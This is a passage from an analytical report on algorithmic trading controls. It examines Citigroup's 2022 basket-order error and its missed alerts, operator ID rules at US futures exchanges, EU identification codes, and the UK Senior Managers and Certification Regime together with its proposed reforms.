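Acting on the alerts would have reduced the sales considerably. Assuming sales were evenly paced, the algorithm sold about $100 million of shares a minute. If a call from the covering desk had led the trader to cancel two minutes after the last alert, he would have sold about $210 million instead of $1.4 billion. Cancelling after five minutes would still have avoided nearly two-thirds of the sales, but it would have been too late to stop the 4% fall in the index, which only an automatic block could reliably have prevented.

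### The independent team's filter

Citigroup set up its second monitoring team, E-Trading Risk and Controls, in 2018 to provide the independent real-time monitoring that regulators require. The team covered every asset class, using a system called HALO that received selected alerts from the firm's trading systems. On 2 May 2022, HALO's filter hid 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders, leaving eight visible.

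Both regulators describe the alerts that the filter hid inconsistently, in some passages as information alerts about large orders and in others as suspension alerts. Suspension alerts seems the better reading, because the PRA refers to 234 of them throughout its findings on the breaches. That number also fits the FCA's count of 242 orders suspended by CitiSmart. Eight were suspended because prices had moved too far, which leaves 234 suspended by its other controls.

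A team covering so many markets probably needs a filter, but this one hid the scale of the problem. 234 suspended orders would be harder to dismiss than eight, which might be part of a normal morning. Grouping the alerts by trader, with a count and a total value, would have shortened the list and still shown the scale.

The team emailed the covering desk about the remaining alerts at 09:31, more than half an hour after the first sale and 20 minutes after the cancellation. It received no reply and followed up four hours later. As with the emails at Knight, the process did not force anyone to acknowledge the message. The delay did no further damage only because the trader had already cancelled the orders.

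### How the trader found the mistake

At 09:07 the trader opened a risk system to check whether a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. He expected to see a long position of $1.075 billion. Instead, the screen showed a short position of $800 million, mostly in European shares and growing quickly. He went back to PTE and found his error.

He needed several attempts to cancel the orders and succeeded at 09:10:30. The regulators do not explain why he had difficulty. At the average rate of selling, those three and a half minutes would account for about $350 million of sales, so a kill switch that someone could operate quickly from outside PTE might have been useful.

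The trader recognised the problem because he knew what the number should have been. Someone on the covering desk could see that the orders were large, but would have had to ask the trader whether he meant to place them. This supports the European rule that makes the trader one of the two people who must monitor an algorithm. But he opened the risk system to check a colleague's booking, and the sales could have continued for longer if he had not needed to.

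### The May 2021 orders that raised no alert

A year earlier, one of Citigroup's systems had sent about 600 orders a second to an exchange without alerting anyone at the firm. XSOR, the router that passes CitiSmart's orders to exchanges, had kept generating child orders from a client's order for algorithmic execution.

The exchange noticed the problem at 14:27. An IT team at Citigroup got approval from the Electronic Execution desk and cancelled the parent order by 14:45. By then XSOR had generated 1,066,493 child orders. At 600 a second this would take about half an hour, so the problem probably began around 14:15. That would mean about 60% of the orders came after the exchange noticed. The PRA does not say when the exchange contacted Citigroup.

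The fault dated from January 2021. The business had asked the technology team to switch off some risk checks in XSOR because CitiSmart already performed them. A software bug also switched off XSOR's checks on duplicate child orders, volume and price, and nobody discovered this for four months.

The duplicate check should have blocked the extra orders and alerted the monitoring staff, but it was switched off. Their screens therefore looked the same as on a day with no duplicates. More attentive staff would not have helped, because no alert appeared.

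A firm can guard against this by regularly sending duplicates through a test environment that copies the live settings and confirming that the check rejects them and raises an alert. It can also count outgoing orders with a separate program. At 600 orders a second, even a crude counter should have triggered within seconds.

### Warnings from auditors and the PRA

The PRA describes repeated warnings before May 2022. In November 2020, Citigroup's internal auditors tested 31 controls in the Delta One business and rated only 61% of them effective. Eight controls were designed to prevent errors and 23 to detect them, and 28 of the 31 were manual. The business therefore relied heavily on people noticing mistakes after they had happened.

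The firm also controlled limits poorly in other areas. Between January 2020 and February 2021, equity derivatives traders made about 985 changes to a limit on the size of automated quotes without the required approval, which they did not know they needed. Only 31 of the changes raised the limit, but the firm could not rely on a limit that traders were adjusting themselves. In September 2021 the auditors reported that independent real-time monitoring existed only in some areas and needed to cover more of the firm's electronic trading.

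The PRA had raised the same concerns in August 2020, when it wrote to firms about trading controls and emphasised automatic hard and soft blocks on large trades. Citigroup assessed itself against the 11 issues in the letter and found weaknesses on all of them. In January 2022, three months before the incident, the PRA again listed preventive controls among the firm's shortcomings.

Citigroup's self-assessment produced 59 planned actions, and the PRA accepts that the firm fixed a significant majority of the issues its auditors and compliance staff had identified by May 2022. But it had not given the European Delta One desk a hard block on the total value of a basket, although the New York Delta One desk, which used the same order system, had had one since May 2013.

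### Did people or systems fail?

Citigroup told Bloomberg that the incident "arose from an individual error that was identified and corrected within minutes". The PRA also calls the trader's input the immediate cause. He had several opportunities to catch the error. Missing the last one is the hardest to excuse because, whatever was wrong with the earlier screens, the final confirmation showed the true value of the remaining orders, and he accepted it.

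Linklaters treats interface design as central to the incident. The trader's usual tool was unavailable, the field he used to check the size showed the wrong figure, and the warning about the total was blank and out of sight. By the time a window showed the correct total, he had already "confirmed" the size once and dismissed a pop-up that traders often saw. Linklaters compares this with aviation, where cockpit designers try to allow for overload and learned carelessness.

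Both explanations are partly true, but the second better explains how a typing error reached the market. A more careful trader would have avoided this mistake, but New York's $4 billion basket limit would have stopped it whoever was trading, and would do the same the next time someone used the wrong field. Citigroup's existing hard block on orders bypassing CitiSmart, set at 95% of a share's average daily volume, would also have stopped every order in the basket.

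People were responsible for those limits too. For nine years, nobody extended the New York block to Europe. In March 2020, staff raised the price movement at which CitiSmart suspended an order from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made markets volatile. Nobody reviewed the setting again until after the incident. At 15%, this control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. The FCA says a 5% threshold would have suspended more.

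The covering desk deserves more criticism than the trader in one respect, because it had accurate alerts and no misleading screen. But managers had given the work to staff who usually monitored different orders, while the experienced team was away. Both regulators took action against the firm, and neither named an individual manager in its notice.

### Penalties and repairs

In May 2024 the FCA fined Citigroup Global Markets Limited £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. The FCA based its calculation on revenue since May 2013, when the New York desk introduced its basket block. It thus treated the missing European block as a nine-year failure, even though it led to a crash on only one morning.

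The German regulator, BaFin, separately fined an affiliated company, Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG, €12,975,000, and the penalty is final (*Announcement Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024). The German firm had outsourced its monitoring and management system for algorithmic trading to London, but BaFin still holds it responsible (*Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024). BaFin also attributes the typing error to one of the German firm's traders, whereas the FCA places the trader on the London firm's desk, and neither regulator explains the difference.

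The three penalties totaled about $92 million at the exchange rates reported at the time, nearly twice the trading loss, whereas Knight's penalty was a small fraction of its loss.

On 5 May, soon after the incident, Citigroup cut the hard limit on a single order from $2 billion to $250 million, and by 6 May it had returned the price control to 5%. On 13 May it added the two missing hard blocks, at $4 billion for a basket and 95% of average daily volume for each share. In July the PRA ordered an outside review, which found that the firm had tested its systems one at a time but had never tested an order's path through all of them. Such a test could have included a trader overriding a soft block by mistake.

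The new limits would stop a repeat of the $444 billion basket, but not every serious error. The $4 billion ceiling is 69 times the basket the trader meant to sell and nearly three times what he actually sold. If someone added a zero to a $58 million basket, the $580 million total would still be under the ceiling, and its orders would average only about $1.7 million each. The main protection would be the desk's $100 million soft limit, which would work only if the trader read the pop-up. The FCA's list of the firm's immediate fixes does not mention the pop-up, the arrangements for covering staff on leave or the filter that hid 226 alerts.

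## A named operator for every algorithm

Citigroup's monitoring screen showed that one trader was behind all 284 alerts on 2 May 2022. An exchange cannot see a firm's internal monitoring, so US futures exchanges require each order to carry a code that identifies the person or team running the algorithm. European orders also carry codes, but these may identify only the algorithm.

### CME's operator ID

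Rule 576 of the CME Group exchanges requires everyone who sends orders to Globex, CME's electronic trading platform, to use a unique operator ID. Traders also call this the Tag 50 ID, after the order message field that holds it. CME Group's *CME Globex Operator ID Requirements* (2020) explains how the rule applies to automated trading systems, including algorithms that only manage the execution of a trader's order.

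The operator is whoever runs and watches the system at the time, even if someone else wrote it or approved its use. CME describes the operator as someone who typically starts and disables algorithms, adjusts their settings and monitors live trading. If a trader deploys a system and a colleague watches it overnight, the overnight orders must carry the colleague's ID.

CME lets one person run any number of systems, provided they can monitor them effectively, but it does not define "effectively". Traders whose systems run beyond a normal shift may keep using their own IDs, but they must be able to show CME how they monitor the systems the whole time. It is unclear whether an alarm that wakes a sleeping trader would be enough, though CME intends an individual ID for someone who "actively monitors at all times", which suggests it would not.

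People who run a system together may share a team ID. CME began registering teams in its fee system in August 2007 because groups were increasingly sharing the work (CME, 2007). The members must be working at the same time, so a shift change that alters the group requires a new ID. If one of three members goes home at 6 p.m. and a colleague takes over, the evening orders need a different team ID. A firm cannot list its head trader on every shift just because that person is financially responsible for the system. A team member who sends an order by hand, for example during a malfunction, must use their own ID.

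Cboe's futures exchange is less strict. A team that monitors a single strategy across several shifts may need only one ID, according to Trading Technologies' *CFE ATS Operator ID FAQ*. This is simpler for the firm, but the exchange has to ask the firm who was on duty.

CME's rule does not require a team ID to include risk managers who review the firm's overall exposure and work separately from the traders. CME's records would therefore usually omit the second watcher that RTS 6 requires. However, a risk manager who intervenes in the system by hand must use their own ID.

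### The ICE rule and the register behind the code

ICE Futures U.S., another American futures exchange, has a similar rule. Operators may not lend their ID to another person or to an automated system, according to the rule text in the exchange's *Settlement of Charges Against Marex Financial* (2024). An automated system needs an ID that identifies the person who operates, administers or monitors it.

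ICE Futures U.S.'s *Trader Identification requirements* (2026) allows a group to share one ID even if its members do different jobs, such as setting prices and watching positions. One ID may also cover several strategies if the same person or team is primarily responsible for them all and the strategies cannot trade with each other. Otherwise each strategy needs its own ID. If two strategies traded with each other under one ID, the exchange could not tell from the ID which had bought and which had sold.

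For IDs that require registration, ICE records the trader's name, employer, email address, phone number, country and role. The firm must also assign a responsible person to each connection its software uses to send orders. That person must have authority to change or withdraw any order sent through it, so ICE should be able to reach someone who can act.

CME requires registration mainly for members, their staff and traders who receive preferential fees, so it does not hold a name for every ID. For other IDs, the clearing member must normally identify the person immediately when CME asks. Some clients pool their own customers' trades in one account without disclosing who those customers are. The clearing member may then have to make the client supply the name, which adds a step to an urgent call.

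The exchanges also want to know whether a person or a program sent each order. ICE Futures U.S. (2026) treats an order that a trader types in as automated if software controls when it goes to the exchange. The pension fund's share sale described earlier would count as automated under this test.

### Two traders CME disciplined

In 2020 CME fined theAlgoLab.com, a company that licensed trading software to customers for a monthly fee. The software made the trading decisions, but the company sent the orders under its customers' IDs. An exchange employee who looked up the ID would have found a subscriber who might not have known how the program worked.

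This mattered because the software sometimes sold or bought more than the market could absorb. Twice, its orders triggered other traders' stop orders, which are instructions to trade once the price reaches a set level. Globex temporarily halted trading in all Swiss franc futures and options. The company paid $105,000, according to CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2020), but the penalty also covered disruptive trading, poor supervision and putting its own orders ahead of customers'. A smaller case is a better guide to the penalty for an ID breach alone. CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2017) reports a $15,000 fine and a five-day suspension for a silver futures trader who used one ID for an automated system while entering orders by hand on the opposite side of the market.

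Timo Mohnani's case concerned the supervision of a trading system rather than the identification of its operator. In April 2017 he removed his system's rule limiting order sizes according to each market's usual volume. On 13 April the system sold small Canadian dollar futures contracts so aggressively that the price fell 59 ticks (the smallest permitted price steps) in 54 seconds. When the market opened on 16 April, the system pushed the price down another 142 ticks in three seconds. CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2018) records that he had left the system unattended on both dates. He paid $30,000 and lost access to CME's markets for 30 business days.

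CME did not charge Mohnani with breaching Rule 576, so his ID was presumably in order. Even an attentive operator would have struggled to stop a three-second fall, but someone watching on 13 April could have restored the missing rule before the market reopened three days later. Mohnani and theAlgoLab.com both settled without admitting or denying the findings.

CME can pursue such cases because it treats an automated trading system as the "agent" of whoever operates it. The operator must supervise the system as it would an employee and is strictly liable for the system's actions. NYMEX's *Issuance of CME Group Market Regulation Advisory Notice RA2403-5* (2024), a filing by one of CME's exchanges, adds that the operator must monitor the system while it runs and act immediately if it causes disruption. The operator must also be able to reconstruct the system's decisions, however sophisticated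 the technology.

### European codes for people and algorithms

By contrast, Article 48(10) of MiFID II requires trading venues to have their members flag algorithmic orders, the algorithms that created them and the people who initiated them. In the UK version of the order-record rules, the article *Identification of the relevant parties* requires the venue to record the member's identity, a code for the person *or* algorithm responsible for the investment decision, and another for the person *or* algorithm responsible for execution.

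Firms also put these codes in the transaction reports they send to regulators. They fill in the decision code only when they choose investments for themselves or for a client who has given them discretion to do so, according to the FCA's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*. The pension fund made its own decision to sell, so the broker would supply only the execution code. That code identifies the person or algorithm that chose the venue or set other conditions of execution, as the FCA's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for execution of a transaction* explains. If the trader chose the algorithm and the algorithm chose the venues, the firm must determine which was primarily responsible.

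When a firm trades its own money with a fully automated strategy, both codes can refer to algorithms. A regulator then knows which algorithm traded but has to ask the firm who was running it. The firm should be able to answer, because Article 1 of RTS 6 requires clear lines of accountability.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017), which sets the transaction-reporting rules, presents the codes in its preamble as a tool for detecting market abuse. This helps explain why they need not name a person. An investigator looking for manipulation may need to compare months of trades by the same program, whoever was on duty. CME's IDs are less convenient for this because they change with the shift. If three teams take turns running one algorithm, its orders appear under three IDs. But CME's system is more useful to an exchange that needs to reach someone at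 3 a.m.

The EU has since applied its approach to crypto-assets as well. Its *RTS on record keeping* (2025) requires crypto-asset firms to identify in their records the person or algorithm behind an investment decision.

### Registering the people who write the code

None of these codes identifies the person who designed the algorithm, unless that person also runs it. FINRA approached this problem through professional registration. Under its Regulatory Notice 16-21, published in 2016, staff at member firms must register as securities traders and pass an examination if they are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying algorithmic strategies for shares and certain related securities, or if they supervise or direct that work from day to day. The examination gives FINRA some assurance that designers know the trading rules before they write a program that might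 break them.

FINRA's requirement does not attach the designer's name to any order, and supervising an algorithm's development is a different job from watching it trade. The requirement also does not cover futures. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2015), usually called Regulation AT, proposed detailed federal rules for automated futures trading. It would have required some trading firms to register with the CFTC and keep their source code available for inspection. The source-code requirement met strong opposition, and the CFTC withdrew the whole proposal in 2020.

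The CFTC replaced it with the Electronic Trading Risk Principles, which require exchanges to have rules to prevent, detect and reduce disruption from electronic trading. The principles leave most of the detail to the exchanges, including how to identify the operator of an algorithm.

### Four roles in three countries

A firm can divide responsibility for an algorithm among four roles. The designer writes or changes the code. The owner approves its use and is responsible for the results. The operator starts the algorithm and adjusts its settings. The monitor watches live trading and should be able to stop the algorithm. Mohnani seems to have filled all four roles himself, but a large firm may spread them across several offices.

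Suppose an engineer in Paris writes an algorithm that trades oil futures on CME. The head of trading in London approves it, and a trader there runs it during the day. At 6 p.m. the trader goes home and a colleague in Singapore takes over monitoring. At 3 a.m. London time the algorithm starts sending faulty orders.

| Role | Person | On CME's overnight orders? | Where else the name should appear |
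|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Engineer in Paris | No | The firm's development records |
| Owner | Head of trading in London | No | The firm's approval records |
| Operator | Trader in London | No, unless still running the system | The ID on daytime orders |
| Monitor | Colleague in Singapore | Yes | The firm's staff rota |

CME's rule works well here if the colleague in Singapore can stop the algorithm. If the colleague can only watch, they have to wake the trader in London when CME calls, while the faulty orders continue. The party operating the system must take immediate corrective action, so the firm should give the colleague monitoring overnight the power to stop the algorithm.

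The division becomes less clear if the trader logs in from home at 3 a.m. and changes a setting. Two people are then running the system together, so they need a team ID. If the firm has not set one up, later orders will carry only the colleague's ID, and an investigator may blame the wrong person for a bad setting. The engineer could also belong in the team if he helps run the system that night, since CME's team registrations include a technical role.

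If the firm used the same algorithm to trade shares in London with its own money, both codes in the venue's records could refer to the algorithm, in which case none of the four people would appear there.

### Whether anyone was watching

An operator ID gives an exchange someone to contact when an algorithm malfunctions. A phone call is too slow to contain a fault that does its damage quickly, but it can limit the damage from a slower one. It can also prevent a fast fault from recurring days later, as it might have done in Mohnani's case.

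The ID is more useful afterwards, when investigators need to connect thousands of orders with the people on duty. It can also help a firm find the orders it needs to cancel. Both uses depend on accurate records. Tanius Technology let several employees enter orders under one ID, kept poor records of who had used which ID, and gave CME inconsistent information about the IDs. It paid $150,000 in three related cases that also covered orders a trader never meant to execute, according to CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2022).

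Even an accurate ID is weak evidence that the operator was paying attention, because the trading software fills it in automatically, whether the operator is watching the screen or asleep. ICE Futures U.S. notes that traders may not see the ID field, since the software can take the ID from their login details.

Records of how quickly the operator acknowledged alerts would be better evidence, as would handover notes signed by both shifts. An exchange could also phone a sample of overnight operators without warning and ask them to describe what their algorithms were doing, although the CME and ICE guidance on operator IDs does not provide for such calls.

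## Which manager answers when an algorithm fails

An exchange can use an operator ID to identify the person who was running an algorithm at 3 a.m., but not the manager who approved the algorithm or decided how many people would watch it overnight. The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) lets regulators hold such managers individually accountable. The US market access rule relies on an annual certificate from the broker's chief executive.

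The UK introduced the regime in response to the 2007–08 financial crisis, replacing a system that those examining the crisis had found inadequate, according to Mondaq's *The King's Speech*, a May 2026 law-firm note. The regime has applied to banks since 2016 and later expanded to most other authorised firms.

### Senior managers, certified staff and everyone else

Senior managers, including the chief executive, chief risk officer and chief operations officer, run the firm or one of its main activities. A regulator must approve each of them before they start. The firm also prepares a statement of each manager's responsibilities and a map showing how these fit together. If the statement makes one manager responsible for electronic trading, that manager will struggle to argue later that it was someone else's job.

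Under the Duty of Responsibility in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a senior manager is liable only if the regulator shows that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the activity at the time, and that the manager failed to take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop the breach. Parliament dropped an earlier version under which managers had to prove that they had acted reasonably.

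Some staff below the senior managers have jobs that could cause significant harm. The firm, not the regulator, must decide when it appoints them, and again every year, whether each is fit and proper for the role, which broadly means honest, competent and financially sound. Under the FCA's *SYSC 27 Senior managers and certification regime*, the firm should let them do the job only if it has certified them.

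Basic conduct rules, such as acting with integrity and due care, apply to almost everyone at the firm, as National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* explains. So even a programmer without a certificate can breach them.

### Who needs a certificate for algorithmic trading

Rule 27.8.23 in the FCA's handbook on systems and controls covers approving the deployment of a trading algorithm, part of one, a change to one or a combination of several. It also covers compliance work, which includes deciding whether an algorithm meets the firm's obligations and having significant responsibility for managing the monitoring of its compliance. Those obligations include both the trading venues' rules and the regulator's.

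The FCA interprets both approving deployment and judging compliance broadly. Using an existing algorithm on a new venue counts as deployment, so someone must approve it even if the code hasn't changed. An algorithm can also count as deployed before it has generated any orders, provided it can generate them. Judging compliance includes testing. The rule applies equally to algorithms the firm buys from a supplier.

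Several people often sign off one change. If a risk manager approves the order limits and an engineer approves the code, both count as approvers and need certificates. If two people of different seniority approve the same aspect, only the more senior one counts. But if the firm's procedures don't require the senior person to review the junior's decision in detail, both count. This prevents a firm from treating a distant executive as the only approver when a junior colleague does all the checking.

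Staff do not need a certificate under this rule to write the code, or to watch alerts if they do not manage the monitoring. The rule might therefore not have applied to the staff who covered Citigroup's alert screen on 2 May 2022. Other rules apply to some of the people this one leaves out. Proprietary traders, who trade with the firm's own money, need a certificate if their activity could significantly harm the firm or its customers. Anyone who directly or indirectly manages a certified employee also needs one, unless that person is already a senior manager.

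### One failure on a desk with 400 algorithms

Suppose a desk in London trades its firm's own money with 400 algorithms. On Monday a developer changes how one of them reads a price feed. On Tuesday the feed sends a blank price for one share, and the new code treats the blank as zero. The share looks extremely cheap, so the algorithm keeps buying it for 12 minutes and the firm loses £6 million.

Several people made this possible or could have limited the damage.

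| Person | Certificate needed? | What they answer for | Records that would help them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Not for writing the code | Taking due care over the change | Design notes; a colleague's review |
| Head of testing | Yes | Judging that the changed algorithm was compliant | A test plan that included missing data |
| Approver | Yes | Letting the change go live | Questions asked before approval, with the answers |
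| Trader | Probably, as a proprietary trader | Watching the algorithm and stopping it | Times of the alert and the response |
| Head of independent monitoring | Yes | Alert settings, staffing and cover | Rotas; results of alert tests |
| Senior manager for electronic trading | No, the regulator approves them | Taking reasonable steps to prevent a breach | Decisions on staff, limits and known weaknesses |

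The approver should be easy to find, because Article 5 of the UK's RTS 6 requires a person designated by senior management to authorise each deployment or substantial update. If the PRA supervises the firm, Monday's change may have needed more than one approval, because the PRA's *Testing and deployment* treats each regional variation as a new algorithm. For example, if the firm uses the same code in four regional versions, it should have tested and approved all four.

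The £6 million loss alone does not prove that the firm broke a rule. But if the tests never included missing data and the firm had no limit on the algorithm's total position, the regulator would have a plausible case against the firm under RTS 6. It could then also consider whether the senior manager had done enough.

Nobody could expect the senior manager to have found the faulty line of code. If the desk changes each of its 400 algorithms once a month, it makes 4,800 changes a year, or 20 on each of 240 working days. Reviewing each change for 15 minutes would take five hours a day. The manager's reasonable steps would mostly involve choosing competent people, giving them enough time and authority, and acting on what they report.

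Suppose a monthly report showed that 30 of the 400 algorithms were overdue for review, including the one that failed. A senior manager who received that report for six months and did nothing would have a weak defence. The defence would be much stronger if the manager had switched off the 30, or had reviewed those with the largest position limits first and capped the others, even if the reviews were unfinished. If the failed algorithm was not among the 30, the backlog would be less relevant, because the regulator has to connect the steps the manager did not take with the breach.

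The senior manager would also want evidence that the controls worked in practice, because a policy requiring them would help much less if nobody had followed it. This evidence could include a current list naming the approver and monitor for each algorithm, the results of unannounced shutdown tests, and a record of what happened after earlier incidents.

A second senior manager might be involved if the price feed belonged to the chief operations officer. Each could have assumed that the other's team had tested for blank prices. Their statements of responsibilities should show who was in charge, but one might refer to "electronic trading" and the other to "trading technology", either of which could cover the feed.

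### The chief executive's certificate in the US

The annual certificate under Rule 15c3-5(e) must confirm that the firm's controls and procedures comply with the rule and that the firm has done its yearly review. If the desk were American, one signature would cover all 400 algorithms, and the certificate would not show who approved Monday's change.

The SEC found Knight Capital's 2012 certificate defective because the chief executive confirmed that Knight had processes for complying but did not certify that its controls complied. A firm can have a process for setting limits and still have no limit on its router. To certify compliance, the chief executive would have needed someone to check whether Knight had the automatic controls the rule required.

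Even a correctly worded certificate might not have prevented the loss. A chief executive has to rely on other people's work, and Knight's 2011 review had mainly confirmed that existing controls worked. A cautious chief executive would ask the managers below to sign certificates too, which could create a useful chain of responsibility or merely add paperwork.

The SEC charged the firm but not its chief executive. It did the same when Merrill Lynch breached the certification requirement.

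### Individuals sanctioned so far

According to Mondaq, there had been no cases under the UK's Duty of Responsibility by May 2026. So no senior manager was sanctioned under that duty for an algorithm's failure in the regime's first ten years.

UK regulators can also act under the conduct rules. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB Bank, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps over outsourcing in a computer migration that went badly wrong. The case shows that a senior manager can be personally liable for a technology failure, but it didn't involve trading. There is no well-known case of either regulator penalising a senior manager under these rules over a trading algorithm.

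In the US, CME fined and suspended Timo Mohnani for leaving his system unattended, but he was running it himself, and the sanction came from an exchange. A closer parallel for managers is the case of Wedbush Securities, a broker that gave clients direct market access without adequate controls. In 2014 the SEC charged the firm and two of its executives with breaching the market access rule, and both executives settled. The case concerned controls over clients' trading in general, not the failure of one algorithm.

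Difficulty of proof may explain much of the UK record. Citigroup's European desk lacked a hard block on basket value for nine years, and several managers may have been responsible for it in that time. Each could say that they had inherited the gap and had more urgent problems to fix first.

Regulators can also resolve a case more quickly by pursuing the firm instead of the manager. A firm can settle, get a discount on its fine and carry on trading, while a manager who may never work in the industry again has a strong reason to contest the case.

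Some managers probably now fix problems before they cause harm, which may help explain why there are few cases. But fear of liability was clearly not enough at Citigroup, where the regime had applied for six years when the $444 billion basket got through the bank's warnings. Firms may also punish people privately, by cutting a bonus or refusing to renew a certificate, which would not appear in any enforcement record.

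The difficulty of proof and the ease of settling with firms seem the most convincing explanations for the lack of cases under this duty. Algorithms are hard to understand, but that can't be the main reason, because the duty has not produced a case in any other area either.

### Whether personal liability improves control

The strongest argument for personal liability is that shareholders pay a firm's fine, while the managers who neglected the controls may lose little. Someone whose career is at risk has more reason to read an audit report or refuse to launch an algorithm without enough staff to watch it. Naming a responsible person has some value even if the regulator never sanctions anyone, because the firm must decide who is in charge before an incident.

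Critics reply that frightened managers may produce evidence of supervision instead of improving controls. On the 400-algorithm desk, the approver could attach a completed checklist to each of the 20 daily changes without ever asking what happens when a price is missing. Merrill Lynch's periodic reviews of its limits had much the same weakness.

Another objection is that managers can be liable for things they don't really control. A manager may be responsible for an algorithm whose supplier won't reveal the code, or for a night desk whose budget someone else controls. The Duty of Responsibility partly addresses this because its standard is what someone in the manager's position could do. A manager who cannot change the budget can still warn those who can, and should keep a copy of the warning as sensible self-protection, although this adds paperwork.

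There is little evidence to settle the dispute. The FCA reported in July 2025 that respondents to an earlier discussion paper widely supported the regime and generally agreed that it was meeting its objectives. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation 2025* (2025) also found support for holding senior managers directly accountable, alongside complaints about unnecessary costs. In a 2020 PRA evaluation, a large majority of surveyed firms thought the regime had improved behaviour.

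All of this is opinion, much of it from firms the regime covers, which have reasons to praise accountability in public and exaggerate its burden. None of these exercises measured whether trading errors became rarer or smaller. A researcher could in principle compare banks with the firms that joined the regime later, but the comparison might not reveal much because serious algorithm failures are rare and firms seldom publish minor ones.

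Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026) reports that the Senior Managers and Certification Regime covers about 139,000 people performing 261,000 functions, and that the FCA estimates compliance costs firms £434.5 million a year. These figures cover the whole financial sector, and the algorithmic trading function presumably accounts for only a small part of them.

### The plan to abolish certification

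The UK government consulted in July 2025 on reforms meant to halve the regime's administrative burden. In April 2026 it confirmed that it would remove certification from primary legislation, according to Mondaq's *Reforming The Senior Managers & Certification Regime*. The Financial Services and Markets Bill, which would do this, had its first reading in the House of Lords on 19 May.

The regulators made smaller changes in the meantime. Since 24 April 2026, firms have had up to six months to tell them about changes to statements of responsibilities. If a firm reorganises its trading business and an algorithm fails four months later, the regulator's copy may still name the previous manager. Mondaq's *Reform Of The SMCR* notes that other changes were stricter. For example, a senior manager could breach the conduct rules by failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that staff report internally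 anything the firm must report to the FCA.

On 22 October 2026 the FCA and PRA proposed to abolish certification, including the algorithmic trading function. Firms would no longer have to identify certified roles or reassess the people in them every year. Katten puts the saving at £133 million a year.

FCA firms would still have to check people's honesty and competence when appointing them and whenever there was reason to, according to National Law Review. The PRA would also require firms to take reasonable steps to ensure that only people of good repute and integrity do the work that now needs a certificate. The FCA is asking whether to keep selected elements of certification, according to Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026).

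The consultations close on 22 January 2027. The regulators aim to publish final rules by the end of June and apply them about six months later, if Parliament passes the bill. Until then, firms must continue to certify their staff.

After abolition, the 400-algorithm desk would still need an approver, because RTS 6 would still separately require one. But the firm would lose an annual prompt to ask whether that person was still suitable. This could matter if someone competent to approve simple execution programs now had to approve machine-learning systems. A well-run firm would reassess that person anyway, under the remaining competence rules.

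For some senior roles, including the head of internal audit, firms would only have to notify the regulator instead of getting its approval. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warn that this could let unsuitable people into these roles. The chief operations officer would still need approval. DLA Piper's *Senior Managers And Certification Regime Reform* (2026) reports that both regulators refer to the operational risks of frontier AI systems and cyber incidents, and that the FCA says chief operations officers are often responsible for the activities most exposed to these risks.

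The FCA also wants to remove SMF18, a senior management function for people with overall responsibility for an area that no other function covers. The regulators think firms have overused it as a catch-all, according to National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms*. If a head of electronic trading is a senior manager only because of SMF18, the firm would have to give responsibility for electronic trading to another senior manager, possibly the chief executive. The person answerable to the regulator could then be less directly involved with the algorithms and more dependent on delegates.

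The FCA proposes new guidance on how far managers may rely on their delegates' work, according to A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification?* (2026). The guidance should at least make clear when a chief executive who inherits 400 algorithms can accept a delegate's assurance and when they must ask for evidence.

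## What UK supervisors found when they inspected firms

The FCA and the PRA cannot watch every firm trade, so between failures they rely largely on records that the firms produce. From 2018 to 2025, the two regulators reported on trading controls in two published reviews and two letters to firms.

### The annual self-assessment

Article 9 of RTS 6 requires a firm to assess its algorithmic trading every year and write up the results in a validation report. According to the FCA's *Algorithmic Trading Compliance in Wholesale Markets* (2018), the assessment covers the firm's algorithms and trading systems, how the firm governs and approves them, and its business continuity arrangements, stress testing and overall compliance with MiFID II. Senior management should review and approve the report.

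A firm that wrote only that it had a kill switch and a policy for using it would not help a supervisor judge whether the switch works. A more useful answer would give the date of the last test, the number of venues where the firm cancelled orders, how long this took and what went wrong.

The FCA can also require a firm to describe its algorithmic strategies within 14 days. A firm with hundreds of algorithms would struggle to write that description from scratch in time.

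The FCA's 2025 review found that some firms' self-assessments left out parts of RTS 6, including IT outsourcing and compliance training. Other firms had out-of-date policies or were slow to fix problems they had found themselves. Some had paid external auditors to check their self-assessments, and these audits often produced recommendations that the firms then tracked. An outside check is probably most useful for catching answers that are confidently stated but wrong, because a supervisor reading only the document will find these much harder to detect than missing sections.

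### Inventories of algorithms and controls

In 2018 the FCA reported that some firms had no suitable process for identifying algorithmic trading across their business. A basic search would find the algorithms on well-established desks but often miss those in areas that used them less. The FCA therefore expects each firm to keep an inventory of its algorithms and trading systems that records their objectives, testing, owners, users and risk controls.

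The PRA (2018) gives more detailed expectations in its supervisory statement SS5/18, which has applied since 30 June 2018. The statement followed a review of firms between November 2014 and March 2017, according to the blog Corporate Law and Governance (2018). It covers all of a firm's algorithmic trading, even in unregulated products such as spot foreign exchange. The PRA also expects the firm to identify the senior manager responsible and record that responsibility in the manager's statement of responsibilities.

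Under SS5/18, firms should keep one inventory of algorithms and another of risk controls. The algorithm inventory should give each algorithm's owner, its approval date, any restrictions on its use, and the regions, instruments and desks the firm approved it for. The control inventory should give each control's current setting, who may change that setting, who receives the control's alerts, and whether a breach stops trading or only produces a warning.

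The inventory of controls can reveal gaps between desks. If Citigroup had listed the basket limits for all its Delta One desks together, a reader could have seen that New York had a hard block and Europe did not. Someone would still have had to check the list for such differences.

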